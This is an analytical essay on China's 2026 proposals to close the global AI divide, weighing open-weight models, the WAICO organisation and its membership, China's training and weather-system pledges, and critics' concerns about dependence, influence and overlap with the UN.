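Suppose a health ministry builds a diagnosis service on a foreign company's model. Its clinics store records in the company's formats, and its staff learn the company's tools. Three years later the price doubles, or the company's government restricts exports. Moving to another supplier would mean rebuilding the software and retraining everyone, so the ministry pays or loses the service. It can lose access overnight because the model runs in someone else's data centre, whereas an imported car keeps running for a while after the manufacturer leaves.

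Cai and Guan take this danger seriously. They argue that foreign technology companies often shape AI in the Global South more than governments do, and that early choices about data standards and platforms are hard to reverse. They name Huawei and Alibaba as well as Google and Microsoft. In his October article, Xue criticises unnamed countries for promoting their own tied set of chips, cloud services and models, which he calls dependence under the name of empowerment. He evidently means the United States, and he does not ask whether a package from Huawei could also create dependence. Cai and Guan, who also work at a Chinese university, acknowledge concerns about dependence on Chinese technology and advise judging it case by case.

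How much dependence matters also varies by country. Cai and Guan sort the Global South into four types. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want control over their own technology and have some means of getting it. India funds access to a public pool of about 18,000 AI chips, according to Brookings. The ASEAN countries of South-East Asia balance competing foreign rules, and most African Union members put development first. Pacific and Caribbean island states rely heavily on rules and support from international organisations. Fiji has much less bargaining power with suppliers than a large country, which can make them compete for its business.

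Open-weight models are the best reply to the dependency objection. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own machines. The supplier can't raise the price of that copy or switch it off. Xue relies on this reply in October, when he proposes that China release good base models for other countries to adapt to their own languages and cultures.

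Developers already use such models widely. Liu reported in July that Chinese open-source models had overtaken American ones in downloads and in the number of new models built from them. Downloads don't show how well a model works or how many of its users live in developing countries. But advice on crops or help with school lessons doesn't usually need the most capable model.

Cai and Guan see three limits to the open-weight reply. Most developers who release weights don't release their training data, so a country can adapt the model but can't fully audit it or change its core behaviour. Licences also vary. DeepSeek uses a permissive one, while Meta restricts commercial use of Llama in services with more than 700 million monthly users, a limit few developing countries need to worry about. The most serious limit is that "free to download is emphatically not free to use", because running and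 adapting a model takes chips and engineers.

Downloading a model also doesn't guarantee access to the next version, because a company that publishes its weights this year may stop next year. The country would still have a working model and time to look for another. This makes open weights a strong answer for India or Brazil, which have their own engineers and computing power. A country with neither would have to rent a foreign data centre to run its free model, and the data centre's owner could still shut the model off.

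## The 2026 proposals: who should close the gap

On 30 April 2026, Xue spoke on Capitol Hill at a public meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had convened on AI's risks to humanity's survival. Xue told him that international efforts were "fragmented", and blamed geopolitics, the speed of the technology and uncertainty about the risks. Sanders then asked how China, the United States and other countries could work together. According to the transcript in I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), Xue wanted China and the United States to drop the idea that they are in a race, cooperate on safety, and jointly build AI capacity in the rest of the world.

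His reason for dropping the race was that, although many of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese today, a disruptive innovation could put companies from other countries ahead in a few years. He said the real competition is between companies, over who can offer better models with less risk to society. His reason isn't very convincing, because a lead that can vanish quickly is usually a reason to compete harder. Chinese leaders also talk about AI as something to win. Nikkei Asia's *Xi dabbles in "AI diplomacy" at Shanghai forum with Thai, Cambodian PMs* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told a Politburo session in April 2025 "to seize this critical moment and win superiority".

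Xue said, without explaining why that day, that if one country is not safe, none is. He and Chen Ying explained in August that many AI applications rest on similar underlying models, so a single flaw can make systems fail in many countries at once. That is a good reason for the United States and China to share safety standards and emergency protocols even if they agree on nothing else.

Xue's argument for joint capacity building is much less developed. He said it would be "frightening" if a few countries and companies held the most powerful tools and everyone else had nothing. He also said the two powers should bridge the divide "not only for the developing world, but also for ourselves", but he did not explain what the countries holding the tools would have to fear.

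His point about safety can fill part of this gap. A fraud ring in a country with no cybercrime unit can use cloned voices to steal from people in Ohio and Shanghai, so the United States and China both gain when that country hires investigators. This supports paying for regulators and emergency response, but it doesn't show that Americans or Chinese would be safer if more countries had powerful models. Wider access could well increase misuse.

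Xue also asserted that the two countries have a common interest in closing the divide, but he did not ask whether each would rather close it alone and get the contracts and goodwill that come with supplying the help.

### What Xue told Chinese readers

Three months later, in an interview that Pekingnology translated, the *People's Daily* asked Xue whether any country other than China had made comparable declarations or taken comparable action. Xue credited the UN and UNESCO. He declined to comment further on the United States and said there was "little reason to expect more from it in this area at present". He said this made China's leadership "all the more important".

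The two positions are compatible, since Xue could want American help without expecting it, but his emphasis changed with his audience. In Washington, he proposed a joint effort and admitted that China's own system of AI regulation "still has weaknesses and problems". To Chinese readers, he presented China as the leader and said no other country was as proactive in guiding AI.

His low expectations had some basis. At a UN dialogue in early July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a way to narrow global inequality, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, in *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative*, notes that the United States was also promoting a Joint Statement on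 AI Opportunities, which 35 countries endorsed in June. That is more than the 29 that signed up to China's new organisation a month later, though endorsing a statement is a smaller commitment than joining an organisation.

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that, after a summit with China that September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account stressed human control. These results fit Xue's proposal on safety but do not include capacity building for other countries, although the subject may have come up in the talks.

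### International public goods

On 20 August, Xue and Chen set out in the *People's Daily* the "international public goods" that China should supply. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. Xue and Chen don't define the term and use it much more loosely.

They sort the goods into four groups. Governance goods are China's methods of regulating AI, such as matching rules to the level of risk and letting companies test products under supervision. Technology goods are mainly open-source models. The institutional good is WAICO. "Empowering" goods are technical assistance, shared knowledge, joint research and training, which should continue until developing countries can innovate for themselves.

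Open models come closest to what economists mean by a public good, because one ministry's download takes nothing from another's. Xue made the same point about data in the interview, saying that a tonne of oil is gone once someone burns it, but everyone can use the same data at once. By contrast, a training place that goes to an official from Kenya can't also go to an official from Laos, and China presumably chooses between them. Calling both open models and training places "public goods" obscures the question of who decides who gets them.

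China could also restrict access to the models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download the weights of the companies' models. Xue and Chen do not mention this possibility. Their main example, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so a university would need about eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load them. Smaller models are more realistic to share with most of the countries Xue and Chen have in mind.

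They cite the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index to show the size of the divide. In April 2024, rich countries scored 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32. They warn that "a few developed countries" may collect the gains while developing countries supply raw data. But in the same passage they say that research on the core technology is concentrated in China and the United States, so if a few countries do collect the gains, China will very likely be one of them.

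Xue and Chen also argue that using AI and governing it strengthen each other. A country that uses AI in its hospitals finds out what goes wrong there, and its regulators can write rules from experience. Good rules then make it safer to expand its use. This is a sensible reason to fund both at once, and the argument fits the two halves of the World AI Capacity Index.

Xue and Chen are vague about what China should do beyond its existing plans. Each of the article's four parts opens with a quotation from Xi Jinping, and the government had already announced the concrete measures. The article is therefore better evidence of how Xue justifies official policy than of what he would add to it. He and Chen give China a large share of the work of closing the gap, but they don't propose a budget or say what other rich countries owe.

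### WAICO and its members

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at WAIC in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a Council makes the decisions, a Secretariat carries them out, and any state may join. WAICO's priorities are building capacity, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN.

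Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Of the 37 members SESEC lists, sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam. Chatham House describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, though the label fits Russia, Belarus and Serbia only loosely.

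India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on SESEC's list, so of the four countries that Cai and Guan single out as wanting control over their own AI, only Brazil has joined. Thailand isn't on the list either, even though its prime minister spoke at the WAIC opening. No Pacific island state is on it, although those countries depend heavily on international organisations for help.

WAICO membership could still give some governments a voice they lack. *Experts praise Beijing's role in bridging global AI divide* (Yang, 2026) cites a UN Trade and Development finding that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, are absent from global discussions of AI governance. How much they would gain depends on how the Council votes and who pays for the Secretariat, and SESEC's account covers neither.

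### What China has pledged and what it has delivered

At WAIC on 17 July, Xi announced China's pledges for the next five years, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes. It will develop AI application centres with six groups of countries: BRICS, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, and the regional bodies of South-East Asia, the Arab world, Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system.

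Anyone can count these, which is a clear improvement on the 2023 Initiative. But the number of training places is small. Five thousand over five years is a thousand a year, or seven or eight a year for each of 130 developing countries if China spread them evenly. That could make a real difference to Lesotho's government but very little to Indonesia's. The ministry also doesn't say how long a course lasts, and a week of seminars would do much less for a regulator than a year of study.

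MAZU may be the most useful pledge for poor countries, because storm warnings have obvious value and a weather service can use the system without training its own model. Each country would still need weather stations and a way to reach people in a storm's path.

By early December 2026, the clearest progress was on WAICO's legal foundations. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. On 9 November, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China was the first country to ratify it. The ministry put the number of founding members at 38, one more than SESEC lists. The Russian government then accepted the agreement in a decision published on 18 November, according to the state news agency Sputnik (2026).

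WAICO was not yet fully operating. In the November statement, the ministry still spoke of preparing the organisation and promised to "advance" its operation, with a focus on practical help for the Global South. The statement gave no figures for training places filled, centres opened or countries connected to MAZU. For now the July measures remain promises, which is no sign of failure less than five months into a five-year programme.

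China has already provided some help. It launched an AI cooperation centre for the BRICS countries in 2024, and Chinese companies helped Laos build a Lao language model in 2025, as Yang reports. Chinese companies have also released open models that people abroad can download. China deserves credit for this help, but it is not evidence that China will fulfil the new pledges.

### Influence and exports

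Many critics think China is offering this help to gain influence and customers. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) is a collection of comments published by the Slovak think tank CEIAS. In it, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that institutions shape rules through the routine work of training officials, setting technical standards and building networks, and that their methods gradually become accepted practice. He fears that WAICO will make state control of information look normal.

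Suppose an official spends six weeks in Shanghai learning to test AI systems against a Chinese standard. Back home, the official writes the requirements for a new government chatbot and naturally uses that standard. Chinese suppliers already meet it, and their competitors would have to adapt. No one has pressured the official, and the chatbot may be excellent, but China has gained a customer and a little influence over the rules.

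Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO is mostly a framework for projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks it may serve China by opening channels for Chinese AI and "building a standing constituency for its UN positions". She expects standards to spread more through models and infrastructure than through documents. The Ukrainian intelligence service goes further and calls access to Chinese AI a tool for long-term influence. The service is hardly neutral, since Ukraine is at war with Russia, a founding member of WAICO, but Blablová reaches a similar conclusion without that stake.

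In the *People's Daily* interview, Xue replies that "the benefits flow both ways". Chinese companies that go abroad to install AI systems and build infrastructure will grow if they do so on market principles. People in other countries may also invent new uses for AI that Chinese companies can bring home.

This candid answer deals well with the complaint about exports. A company that sells a clinic a good diagnostic tool at a fair price has helped the clinic. Sales were also part of WAIC itself. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports a record 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, but does not specify how much would come from developing countries.

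But the reply doesn't address influence. Both sides can profit from a sale while one becomes dependent on the other, as happens when a ministry can't afford to leave its supplier. A company can lock in its customers this way without violating market principles. Xue would have a better answer if the training taught officials to compare suppliers, audit models and negotiate contracts, including with Chinese companies. He and Chen want developing countries to have stronger regulators and negotiators, but it is not yet clear whether the 5,000 places will train them.

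Some observers in developing countries see the offer more favourably. Alex Gakuru, who directs a centre for technology law in Kenya, told Yang that China's approach is based on partnership and does not depend on aid. He cited the Lao model as an example of a country keeping control of its language and culture. Yang's article appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, under a laudatory title, so it does not show how common this view is. Bilal Habib Qazi, an analyst in Islamabad, gives a more balanced judgement in *Asia Times* (2026). He says the training and centres address "a real gap" and that developing countries should engage with the invitation to help write the rules. He also sees the offer as conventional great-power diplomacy and would judge it by what China delivers.

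Blablová notes that Washington briefly required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models, and thinks China may look like the steadier partner as a result. That advantage would shrink if Beijing restricted downloads of Chinese model weights, or if Chinese companies released fewer models for commercial reasons. The economist Alicia García Herrero, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, points out that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone may download. Poor countries benefit from cheap models, but a company that earns little from them may stop releasing them.

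### WAICO and the United Nations

The other main objection is that WAICO will draw work and authority away from the UN. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) stresses that WAICO operates outside the UN system. Caster counts it among the parallel institutions China is building under its own leadership.

Xue told the *People's Daily* that the idea of WAICO replacing the UN in some areas was "a complete misconception". The UN has 193 member states, which gives it legitimacy and the power to bring countries together, and a government that ignores a UN measure faces moral condemnation. But someone still has to turn decisions into practical work. Xue thinks WAICO can do that, and that the two therefore complement each other.

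He has some support from the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres would probably be polite about any body that so many member states had just founded, but he would have been unlikely to attend if he saw it as a serious threat to the UN. WAICO also has no realistic chance of replacing the UN, since it has 38 members and the UN has 193.

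Xue's division of labour doesn't match his description of WAICO a few weeks later. In August he and Chen called it a platform on which countries could take part equally in "governance dialogues" and coordinate their policies and rules. The UN's new global dialogue on AI governance has much the same purpose. WAICO would complement the UN fairly well if it only trained engineers and built shared computing centres, but the two will overlap once WAICO's members also negotiate rules.

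Xue has complained about this kind of overlap for years. He told Sanders in April that international efforts were too fragmented, yet by July he was defending another organisation, WAICO. It could still be worth having if it delivers help that the UN doesn't, but he has not explained how it would avoid adding to the "maze of rules". Nor does he address Blablová's point about a constituency for China's positions. WAICO's members could agree on a position in Shanghai and then vote together in New York, which would increase China's influence inside the UN without reducing the UN's role. Brazil and Indonesia are big enough to refuse, but a small country that gets its weather service and training places from China would find it harder.
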